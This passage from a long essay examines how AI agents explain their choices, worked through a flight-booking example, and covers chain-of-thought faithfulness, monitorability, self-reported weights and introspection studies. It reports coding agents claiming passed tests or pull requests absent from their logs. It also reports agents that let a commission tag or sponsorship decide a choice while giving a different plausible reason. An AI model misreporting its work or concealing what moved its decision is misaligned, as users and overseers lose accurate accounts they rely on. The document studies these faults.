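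HabitusMem rebuilds its records from the raw history, so a correction to a record would be lost at the next rebuild unless the software also added it to the history. When a user asked an assistant to forget a liking for modernist architecture, HabitusMem kept a record of the withdrawn preference, and the agent used it to reject three answers that restated the preference in other words. Lu and colleagues argue that the agent could not have recognised those answers if the preference had simply been deleted. A user who wanted the information gone might object to the record being kept.

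ChatGPT's memory controls in 2026 involve a similar compromise. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it by typing a correction or highlighting a passage to change. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes future references less likely but does not delete the original source. Another option deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off, but leaves past chats in place. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* explains that deleting a chat does not remove a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

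Under a reply that draws on personal information, ChatGPT may also show a list called Sources, which can include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email. This clearly improves on the original design, in which memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", as OpenAI told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Two gaps remain for someone checking why a flight was chosen. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and sources that the memory can draw on, so a preference missing from it may still have influenced the reply. The Sources list also shows where information came from but not how much any of it influenced the reply.

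### What to save with each preference

A user can check "because you prefer this airline" only if the agent's software saves the preference's source, date, scope and confidence, along with a way to correct it. Suppose the user in the flight example is now booking a holiday, six of the eight trips on B's airline were business trips for which the employer chose the flight, and the other four of the ten trips were private.

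| Preference | Source | Date | Scope | Confidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land by 18:00 | The user's words in this request | Today | This trip | Stated | Edit the request |
| Home airport | The user's settings | Last year | All trips | Stated | Change the setting |
| B's airline | 8 of the last 10 bookings, 6 of them the employer's choice | January 2025 to September 2026 | Unclear for holidays | Weak, with 2 of 4 private trips | "Ignore this airline history" |
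| A free afternoon | None | None | None | None | Remove from the explanation |

A decision record should cite the user's exact words or the list of bookings rather than a summary. It should also identify whose preference it is, because families share accounts. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that people speak to, likewise lists identity, provenance (where a piece of information came from, and when) and a period of validity as parts of long-term memory.

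The date of a preference lets a user see whether it is old. For a preference inferred from several events, the software needs the dates of the first and last events, because eight bookings in one month of a temporary job are weaker evidence of a lasting preference than eight spread over two years.

The scope of the trip history matters most in this example. Across all ten trips, the user seems to have chosen B's airline 80% of the time. Across the four private trips, the figure is 50%, which hardly shows a preference. B would still win without the airline term, as the earlier recalculation showed, but "the airline you usually fly" would no longer be a good reason to give for choosing it.

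A numerical confidence score can easily make a claim look more certain than it is. Lu and colleagues caution that the probabilities a language model assigns to its words are not calibrated estimates of whether a claim about the user is true, and their records describe the strength of the evidence in words. A count such as "2 of 4 private trips" is better still, because the user can check it.

A score based on feedback can mislead as well. Leto gives each memory m a usefulness score, which starts as a forecast u₀ and changes with each outcome o, where 1 is good and 0 is bad:

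u(m) = (k·u₀ + o₁ + … + oₙ)/(k + n)

The constant k sets how many outcomes the forecast counts as. Suppose the airline preference starts with a forecast of 0.5 and k = 4. If the user then accepts three flights on this airline because they are cheap, the score rises to 5/7, or about 0.71, although the user still doesn't care about the airline. Chen and Paracha acknowledge this problem, which arises because every memory used in a reply shares the credit for its outcome. They describe the score as a rule for deciding which memories to use first, so an agent should not present it to the user as confidence that the preference is real.

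A user's correction has to change the agent's later choices as well as the text on the screen. If the user answers "that was my employer's choice", the software should save the reply with its date, limit the airline preference to business trips and score the flights again before the agent buys a ticket. The old entry should stay in the audit trail, marked as superseded, because it may have influenced earlier bookings that the user wants to understand.

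## How does a reason given afterwards differ from a record of the decision?

Saving the source of each preference lets a user check that the preference is real, but a real preference may not have affected the choice. Suppose the agent picks flight C and explains that it is "nonstop and lands earliest". Both statements are true, and many travellers would like both features. But the user never asked for an early arrival, and among flights that meet the 18:00 limit, landing earlier doesn't raise the agent's score.

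Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model decided. "Nonstop and lands earliest" is a plausible reason for choosing a flight. "The booking site earns a commission on flight C" is less appealing but may be faithful. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people rely on it. Their example is a judge who reads a program's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation is the program's reasoning.

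Readers' ratings can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Ratings therefore measure plausibility. In the film study by Wardatzky and colleagues, readers gave the highest ratings to explanations from a model that had no information about why the film was chosen.

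Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words its answer supposedly depends on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong, so the highlights don't show how it reached the answer. Users would still make better decisions with them, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights.

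Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and kinds of input. For example, an agent's explanations might be faithful enough for searches without sponsored fares but misleading for searches with them.

### Four accounts of the same choice

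A user who asks why the agent chose C could receive four kinds of account.

| Account | Example for C | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log | Four offers arrived at 10:02, and the agent bought C at 10:05 | What the agent received and did | Why it preferred C |
| Chain of thought | "C is nonstop and gets in at 13:00, which leaves plenty of time" | That the model wrote this before it chose | That these words influenced the choice |
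| Rationale written afterwards | "Nonstop and lands earliest" | That the model can give a reason for C | That the reason played any part |
| Explanation computed from the scoring rule | C 0.85, B 0.80, with 0.40 of C's score from the commission | How the rule ranked the flights | That the rule made the choice |

The software around the model writes the execution log as the agent works, so the log doesn't depend on the model's description of itself.

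A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Because it comes first, it can influence the choice, unlike a rationale written later. Whether it does has to be tested, and some experiments have found that the stated reasoning differed from what produced the answer. The saved text may also be incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied thousands of sessions with coding agents and found separate thinking text in only 11.5% of them. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had kept summaries.

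Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model has no access to the internal processes behind its output, so it produces an explanation of its own choice in the same way as any other text. This is one reason they give for doubting such explanations. Another is that asking for an explanation can change the decision. Software should therefore save the choice before it asks the model for reasons.

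A computed explanation is exact only if the agent used the formula, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist that developers test any claim that a system is interpretable by design. One test is fidelity, which measures how often the formula picks the same option as the agent. High fidelity does not prove that the agent used the formula, because different formulas can pick the same option. For example, a formula that gives 0.40 points to the earliest arrival would pick C, and so would one that gives 0.40 points to the flight that pays a commission. To distinguish them, a tester needs a search in which the flight that pays a commission is not the first to land.

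### From program traces to reconstructed reasons

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, took its explanations directly from its own workings. It applied if-then rules supplied by experts and prompted the physician for any facts it needed. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's makers, traces the explanations to a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the rule behind the current question in program code. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the question to physicians, and Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

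*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977, describes how MYCIN built a "history tree" during a consultation. The tree recorded its goals, the rules it tried for each, which rules succeeded and why the others failed. In one example, MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply, under which an infection caught outside hospital, together with three facts already established about the organism, would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moved up the tree to the larger goal of identifying the organism. HOW moved down the tree to the basis for a fact, which for one of the three was the physician's answer to question 11.

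These answers were faithful because MYCIN took them from the rules it had applied. The history tree also showed what had blocked the relevant rules, so MYCIN could explain why it had not reached a conclusion. A travel agent can likewise answer "why not D?" from the saved reason for dropping D.

But a faithful trace can still leave out what the user wants to know. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) discusses a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. A physician could learn from the trace that the program multiplied the dose by 0.75 when blood calcium was above 10, but not why calcium mattered. It matters because high calcium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's rhythm. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew the medical reason, but the program could run without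 it, so it wasn't in the code.

Swartout solved this by having another program write the dosing advisor from medical facts and general principles, and record each step. His system, XPLAIN, could then justify a lower dose by citing the effect of calcium on the heart. MYCIN's makers found the same gap in their program, which lacked what they called "support knowledge", the reasons its rules held.

In the flight example, a trace would show that a nonstop flight earned 0.35 points, but not that the agent had guessed this weight, unless the software had also saved where the weight came from.

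Swartout also warned against explanations written in advance, because programmers can change the program and forget to update the text. A booking site's notice that it "ranks flights by your preferences" could stay on the page long after a developer had changed the ranking to favor flights that earn the site a commission.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected to traces for a different reason. They thought a detailed list of problem-solving steps suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than its users. They used a separate problem-solving process to reconstruct an explanation for the user. This can make the account clearer, but it no longer has to follow the steps the program took. A language model's rationale is also a reconstruction, though a user who reads "I chose C because" may well take it for a trace.

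People reconstruct their reasons too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people may have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. It also cites a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues secretly altered the outcomes of people's choices, and the participants could still give convincing reasons for outcomes they had not chosen.

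Wang concludes that researchers should be as careful with a language model's reasons as psychologists are with people's, which they treat as evidence to check. An agent is easier to check than a person in one respect, because a tester can give it the same request and offers again with one detail changed and no memory of the first attempt.

### Testing "nonstop and lands earliest"

Suppose the fare data mark C with a commission tag. The tag is a cue, meaning a feature of the presentation that may sway the agent even though the user never asked for it. C scores 0.45 and B scores 0.80 on the user's preferences alone, so C can win only if the tag adds a hidden bonus of more than 0.35. Suppose the bonus is 0.40. The table shows the original choice and the results of three counterfactual tests.

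| Change | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | C |
| C lands at 17:00 instead of 13:00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | C |
| C has one stop | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | B |
| C loses its commission tag | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | B |

A tester working with a real language model would see only the last column, but that is enough here. The agent still picks C when C lands four hours later, so the early arrival was not a reason. Without the tag, the agent picks B, so the commission decided the choice.

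The reason "nonstop" is partly right, because the agent would not have chosen C if it had included a stop. But B is also nonstop, so this can't be why the agent preferred C to B.

A tester who changed both named features at once would miss this. If C had a stop and landed at 17:00, the agent would switch to B, and the whole rationale would appear to pass. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a measure of this kind, comprehensiveness, which is how much the result changes when a tester removes the features an explanation names. A companion measure, sufficiency, keeps only those features. With only stops and landing times left, B and C would tie at 0.35, so the rationale can't explain the choice between them.

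The test needs the offers saved in the execution log, because a new search would change the fares, and the missing tag would no longer be the only difference. It also needs the same model version and settings, with the purchasing tool switched off.

### Why a rerun can mislead

As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a language model can give different answers to an identical input. A single rerun may therefore produce a different flight by chance, and the tester has to compare how often the agent picks C with and without the tag:

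effect of the tag = P(C | tag) − P(C | no tag)

Suppose the agent picks C in 80% of runs with the tag and 30% without it, an effect of 50 percentage points. A tester who ran each version once would get C both times in 24% of cases (0.8 × 0.3) and might wrongly conclude that the tag didn't matter. Small effects take many more runs to detect. If removing the tag lowered the rate only from 80% to 70%, the margin of error with 100 runs of each version would still be about 12 points, larger than the 10-point effect.

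These rates describe how the agent generally behaves and can't show what happened in one booking. The agent would have picked C in 30% of runs even without the tag, so the user can learn only that the tag probably made the difference.

Trivial edits can also change a language model's output. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a missing comma. Deleting the tag changes the text as well as the information in it, so a careful tester would also replace the tag with a neutral label and check how often that alone changes the choice.

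A cue's influence is harder to detect when two cues are each sufficient to decide the choice. Suppose C also carries a "top pick" badge, for which the agent adds another 0.40 points, bringing C's score to 1.25. Removing either the tag or the badge lowers the score to 0.85, which still beats B. Each test on its own seems to show that the removed cue didn't affect the choice, but with both cues removed, C falls to 0.45 and loses. To be sure of catching such cases, a tester has to try every combination of cues, and ten cues that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations.

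Cues can also interact. The agent might favour a flight with a commission tag only when that flight is first in the list, perhaps because the agent reads the top result more closely. The tag would then strongly affect the choice in a search that lists C first, but have no effect in one that lists C third. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers who test a model by removing parts of the input commonly assume that each part contributes independently, an assumption they themselves do not necessarily endorse. A result from one list of offers is therefore not enough to establish a general fact about the agent.

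Finally, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a model may ignore its input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, models may still label a text positive or negative after a tester has removed every word that expresses a feeling. If the agent learned in training to favour C's airline, removing the tag would not change its choice, and the tester would still not know why it chose C.

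### What agents report about their own work

Agents also write accounts of whole tasks, such as the message a coding agent leaves when it has finished. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the execution logs from 5,851 sessions by real developers, containing 355,942 tool calls. They used a language model to split each message into claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions. They also asked a model to reconstruct the kinds of action from the message alone, and it scored about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

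The one-in-eleven figure mostly reflects how short the summaries are. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, so under this method a typical message could have covered at most 7% of a typical session. The share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse message was at most a weak sign of bad work.

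Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could also compare what the agent planned, did and reported in 2,327 sessions. When the agent followed its plan, the report matched the log well. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the log (rank correlation 0.55). A travel-booking agent with this tendency might plan to compare an airline's own fares with those on a search site, fail to load the airline's page, and still report that it had compared them. A user who saw only the plan and the report would find no discrepancy.

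This comparison looked at the order of the agents' actions, sorted into just six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. It doesn't show that the reports were false or that the agents meant to mislead anyone. However, some individual claims lacked support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained no test run. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but its log contained no such action.

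How common such claims are remains unknown. A language model classified 35.3% of the claims as unsupported, but when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56% and found them too lenient towards the agents. They draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. All the sessions involved coding, and 83% used Claude Code, so the rates for agents that book travel could be quite different.

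### Can a reconstructed reason still help?

Wang discusses language models that explain people's decisions, as an agent does when it tells a user why they keep choosing an airline. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. For example, an agent may correctly predict that the user will accept B and attribute this to loyalty to the airline. That reason is plausible, but the explanation would be wrong if the user's employer chose most of the earlier flights.

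Wang argues that current evidence often supports the first two achievements but not the third. To claim an explanation, researchers would have to specify what it explains, rule out the possibility that the model simply attaches reasons to a known choice, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the setting they tested. For airline loyalty, suitable evidence would come from private trips on which the user could choose between similar flights at similar prices. Wang also distinguishes whether a text matches the model's computation from whether it matches the person's thinking. "I chose B because you are loyal to this airline" makes a claim about both, so it could be wrong about either.

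A reconstructed reason can still help a traveller decide whether to accept the agent's choice, which may matter more to them than what caused it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. In medicine, for instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. A travel agent could say that flight C lands two hours and ten minutes before flight B and costs €40 more. The user can check both facts against the offers and decide whether the earlier arrival is worth the money, without knowing how the agent ranked the flights. Wang accepts this use of rationales, as long as nobody presents them as evidence of what produced the decision.

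The reply works less well when the user wants to contest the choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the user reads that C is "nonstop and lands earliest", answers "I don't care about landing early" and asks the agent to choose again. The commission decided the choice and the early arrival never counted, so C still scores 0.85 and the agent picks it again, perhaps with a new reason.

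## Can a language model report truthfully how it weighed the options?

When a program ranks flights with a formula, the formula contains the weight given to each factor. When a language model reads the offers and picks a flight itself, there are no written weights, and the model may not hold them as separate numbers. To find out how much price counted, a person can read the chain of thought the model wrote before it chose, or ask the model, and researchers have tested both kinds of report.

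### Hints in the chain of thought

To test whether a chain of thought is truthful, testers usually ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the testers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The reveal rate is the share of switches in which it does.

Suppose an agent normally picks B, and the tester adds "a colleague recommends C" to the request. In 100 runs with this hint, the agent switches to C 40 times, and its chain of thought mentions the colleague in 12 of those 40 runs, so the reveal rate is 30%. If the agent also picks C in 10 of 100 runs without the hint, the hint explains only about 30 of the 40 switches, and the reveal rate is closer to 12 in 30, or 40%.

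An early study by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often relied on hidden cues and then left them out of their reasoning, according to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026). In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models usually did not mention the hints, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers.

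Other researchers edit the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on the faithfulness of reasoning models, describes experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. In the flight example, a tester could change "B costs €40 more than A" to "B costs €140 more than A" and let the model continue from there. If the model still picks B, that comparison probably had little effect on the choice, although the model may instead have noticed the error and gone back to the fares.

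Reveal rates depend on the model and the task, so no single rate applies to all language models. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that used only one set of exam-style questions and one kind of hint, which invites the model to agree with the user. Xiong and colleagues found that a model's internal drafts may be more faithful than its final text.

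A hint test detects a cause that is missing from the explanation. Tapwal and colleagues looked for the opposite fault, an explanation that changes when the decision doesn't. They had five small open models judge which of two summaries was better. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, and only their labels changed. The models often rewrote their explanations when the labels changed, even though they gave the same verdict.

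The size of this effect is doubtful. The researchers report average scores of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical explanations and 1 means completely opposed ones. Unrelated texts would score about 0.5, and it's hard to see how two explanations of the same verdict could differ more than that. The researchers also give no margins of error.

### Can a reader see what drives the model?

AI companies read chains of thought to catch agents that are about to do something they shouldn't. They call a model monitorable if a reader can tell from its reasoning what is driving its behaviour. *Lie to Me* distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. For example, an agent might write "B is nonstop and within the budget" and omit a colleague's recommendation, even though all three factors influenced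 its choice.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, on 3 September. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, the technical description published with a release, as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of output. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

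These are OpenAI's own tests, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a result that reflects badly on its new product. The tests don't show how often Astra would leave out a reason for choosing a flight, but they give reason to doubt that more capable models will write more informative reasoning. A developer who replaces an older model with Astra should expect the saved chains of thought to be weaker evidence than before.

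### Asking a model for its weights

A model that leaves a factor out of its reasoning may still be able to report it when asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this for attribute weights. They trained models to have particular weights so that they could check the models' reports against them.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo or others choosing between loans or vacations. Each choice had two options that differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, where a negative weight meant that the character wanted less of that attribute. The character then chose the option with the higher weighted sum, calculated the same way as for the flights. Because the weights were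 random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no help in guessing his preferences.

The researchers generated 50 choices for each character and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all 5,000. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

Next they had to find out which weights the models had actually learned. They gave each model 50 new choices per character and applied logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights under which the observed choices are most likely. In its simplest form, for options a and b with values a₁ to a₅ and b₁ to b₅ on the five attributes, it assumes that

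P(a over b) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + β₅(a₅ − b₅)

If a model keeps picking the condo with lower ceilings even when that condo is smaller, the β for ceiling height is strongly negative. The β values are the weights the model acted on. They matched the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

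Finally, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice for each character and to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. This took place in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices. The researchers asked ten times per character and averaged the answers.

The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the same models answered without the preference training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result.

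The researchers then trained the models to report better, using correct reports for half of the characters and testing on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested the models on 100 new characters making new kinds of choice. The models had no trained weights for these choices, so they used their native ones, such as their own idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer.

| Weights the model had to report | Training in reporting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
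|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the examples | No | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned from the examples | Yes | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native | No | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native | Yes | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The improvement in native weights matters most for a booking agent, since nobody trains an agent on 50 choices by each traveller. It suggests that a developer could improve a model's reports about real choices by training it to report its weights using artificial examples, where the right answer is known. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, which the trained models came close to.

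### What a correlation of 0.54 means for one booking

A correlation of 0.54 over 500 attributes is clearly better than chance, but it is much weaker evidence that the reported weights are accurate for one flight. The reported weights account for 29% of the variation in the actual ones (0.54² ≈ 0.29).

A traveller is more likely to ask which of two features counted more. If reported and actual weights follow a bell curve, a report puts two features in the right order with probability

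1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 68% for a correlation of 0.54 and 77% for 0.74, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These figures are rough because the weights in the experiment did not exactly follow a bell curve. At 0.54, a statement such as "price counted more than the nonstop flight" would be wrong about one time in three. A traveller who asks only once would probably get a less accurate answer, because the researchers averaged ten answers.

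Even a perfect correlation wouldn't guarantee that the reported weights are correct, because correlation ignores differences in scale. Suppose an agent's actual weights are 80 for price, 50 for nonstop and 20 for the airline, and it reports 60, 50 and 40. The correlation is 1. If the price weight is again spread over €100, the familiar airline is worth €25 under the actual weights and €67 under the reported ones. A user who read the report would think the airline mattered far more to the agent's choice than it did.

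Software can catch some false reports by recalculating each option's score with the reported weights. If the agent bought B and reports weights of 0.75 for price, 0.175 for nonstop and 0.075 for the airline, then A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.70. A ranks first under those weights, so the report must be wrong or incomplete. Passing this check proves little, because B ranks first under many sets of weights.

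The experiment also told the models which attributes to report on. The researchers discarded any answer that left out an attribute or made one up, so the correlations don't measure how often models do either. An agent that picked C because of the commission could report quite accurately how much price, stops and airline had counted, but never mention the commission to the user.

### Introspection or a remembered fact?

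The models may have been repeating learned facts rather than examining their own decisions. While learning to choose for Macbeth, a model could have separately learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and it could later repeat that fact without drawing on whatever drives its choices. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that true reports alone don't establish introspection. They also require that a report depend on something inside the model that the input alone doesn't reveal, which they call privileged access, and that the model represent something about its own processing, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be right every time without doing anything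 that deserves to be called self-monitoring.

They applied these conditions to earlier studies that seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, and the model learned to predict the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input did at least as well as the model. When they made the groups unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

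In another study, Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had altered their internal state. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its internal state. The four open models they tested often reported an internal alteration anyway, so they may only have been detecting that something was unusual. (Claude's internals are not open to outsiders, so this doesn't directly refute the original result.)

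The weight-reporting experiment is more convincing. Singh and colleagues say it has strong controls against guessing from the input, because the model can't infer random weights from the question. Like the researchers who ran it, they caution that the model may be retrieving stored knowledge about itself.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models, and looked for an answer in the model's internal workings, which anyone can study. In one prompt, they ask which of two hotels Prometheus would prefer, given each hotel's distance to the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and building age.

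Early in its training, the largest model chose well but couldn't describe how. Its actual weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reported weights correlated with the actual ones at only about 0.25. After more training on choices alone, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but none of them learned to report accurately in the same way. For two of them, the correlation between reported and actual weights was negative. An agent's record of good bookings is therefore no evidence that it can explain how it chose them.

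Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. They compared 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, where only one model in each pair reported truthfully. The parts that mattered for the two tasks overlapped more in the truthful models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. The truthful models relied most on layer 38 for both choosing and reporting, while the untruthful ones relied most on layer 38 for reporting but on layer 49 for choosing. The researchers suggest that the untruthful models stored the preferences too late in the series for the parts that put things into words to use them. In a further experiment that supports this, they confined the training to roughly the first quarter to half of a 40-layer model, and its reports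 became markedly more accurate.

This is evidence that some true reports share a cause with the choice. Atkinson and colleagues call a report introspective if it is accurate and arises from the process it describes. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, since a report can meet Atkinson's definition without the model representing its own processing. The two papers therefore disagree partly about what "introspective" means.

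For a traveller, what causes the agent's report matters more than what the report is called. Suppose a user who normally cares most about price writes "this time I just want to be comfortable". An agent that repeats a stored fact may still report its usual emphasis on price after choosing for comfort, whereas a report that arises from the choice should reflect the new priority. These experiments trained the preference weights into the models over thousands of examples, so they don't show what happens when a user changes those weights with one sentence.

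The internal test can't yet certify that a particular agent reports truthfully either. The scores of truthful and untruthful models overlap, and a low score is only weak evidence that a model reports falsely. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which someone booking through ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't have.

### Asking for reasons can change the choice

Asking a model to explain its choice may change the choice. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 language models choose between two gambles at a time, such as a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing against another option. They asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a short mathematical explanation.

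Conversational models, which have no special training in mathematical reasoning, often chose differently when they had to explain their choice. Giving a one-sentence explanation usually moved them towards the gamble with the higher average payoff, and giving a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the conversational models, and two open reasoning models changed their choices when they had to give a mathematical explanation.

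So an agent might buy A when it only has to choose and B when it also has to give a reason. Asking for a reason may help, since a short explanation often improved the choices in this experiment. But if a tester adds "explain your choice" to a prompt that lacks it in real bookings, the test may produce decisions that the agent wouldn't make for its users. A counterfactual test should therefore keep the request for reasons identical in every run.

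If the model hasn't been told to expect a question about its reasons, asking after the choice is saved can't affect the choice, but the answer is then a rationale written afterwards. An instruction at the start of the conversation to "choose a flight and then explain why" can still affect the choice, because the model reads it before choosing. Ge and colleagues did not compare explaining before a choice with explaining after it, and their gambles came from only three basic pairs, so the size of the effect for flights is unknown.

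### Harder decisions

Choosing between two condos described by five numbers each is simpler than planning a real trip, which can involve connections, baggage rules and a hotel whose price depends on the arrival date. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on harder decisions. Six language models played Texas Hold'em against each other and against simple programs. Before each move, the model had to state its reasoning in a fixed format. Another language model then compared the explanation with the move and with facts about the game, such as the estimated chance of winning. It marked explanations as rationalised if they were contradictory or implausible, or left out something relevant to the decision.

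Before any shared cards were dealt, 31% of the explanations were marked as rationalised. The figure rose to 61% once the first shared cards appeared and stayed between 61% and 65% for the rest of the hand. It was higher for risky moves (77%) than for others (38%).

These judgements measure whether an explanation fits the state of the game, not whether the stated reasons produced the move. The researchers reran some decisions after changing one of a model's recorded beliefs about an opponent, such as how aggressively it played. The move changed in about a quarter of cases, usually in the expected direction, so these beliefs did influence play. But the experiment did not check whether the explanations gave the real reasons for the moves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the auditing also became less reliable in the later stages, so the judge, like the players, may have made more mistakes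 in harder positions. However, a separate rule-based checker found the same trend, from 15% before the shared cards to 39% at the end of the hand. If travel is similar, an agent that can explain a one-way flight reasonably well may do worse with a week-long trip, where the user has more choices to check and needs a true explanation more.

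## Do travel and shopping agents disclose what moved their choice?

A booking site earns money from what an agent picks, whereas nobody stood to profit from the model's answer in the experiments with hints, invented characters and poker hands. In the flight example, C pays the site a commission, and an agent that favours C for that reason can still tell the user that C is "nonstop and lands earliest". When researchers tested this kind of conflict with sponsored flights, the agents usually didn't disclose the sponsorship.

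### Sponsored flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as travel assistants on a booking site. Each user wanted to fly to Mumbai that day, and the model saw two flights from New York with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from an airline that sponsored the site, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The paper describes the sponsored fare as almost twice the other, but these ranges make it more than twice on average.

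The system prompt, which holds the site's standing instructions to the model, included a request, but not a requirement, to put sponsors first. In one version, the request was to "prioritize displaying" sponsors' flights, and in another it was to try to guide customers towards buying them. Changing the wording made no significant difference.

In the first experiment, each model had to recommend one of the two flights. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored one more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Claude's figure is an average across two conditions. It never recommended the sponsored flight when it reasoned at length first, so it must have done so in about 56% of trials when it answered directly.

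The prompt also mentioned the user's circumstances, such as working as a neurosurgeon or in fast food. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight in 64.1% of trials with apparently wealthy users and 48.6% of trials with poorer ones. The paper gives three different versions of this gap for Gemini 3 Pro, and only one, 65% against 8%, fits the model's overall rate of 37%. The two groups also had different reasons to travel, such as a concert or a relative who needed care, so the models may have reacted partly to hardship or urgency rather than to wealth alone.

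Wu and colleagues then told the models how much money the user had and what commission the site would earn. They fitted the choices to this formula:

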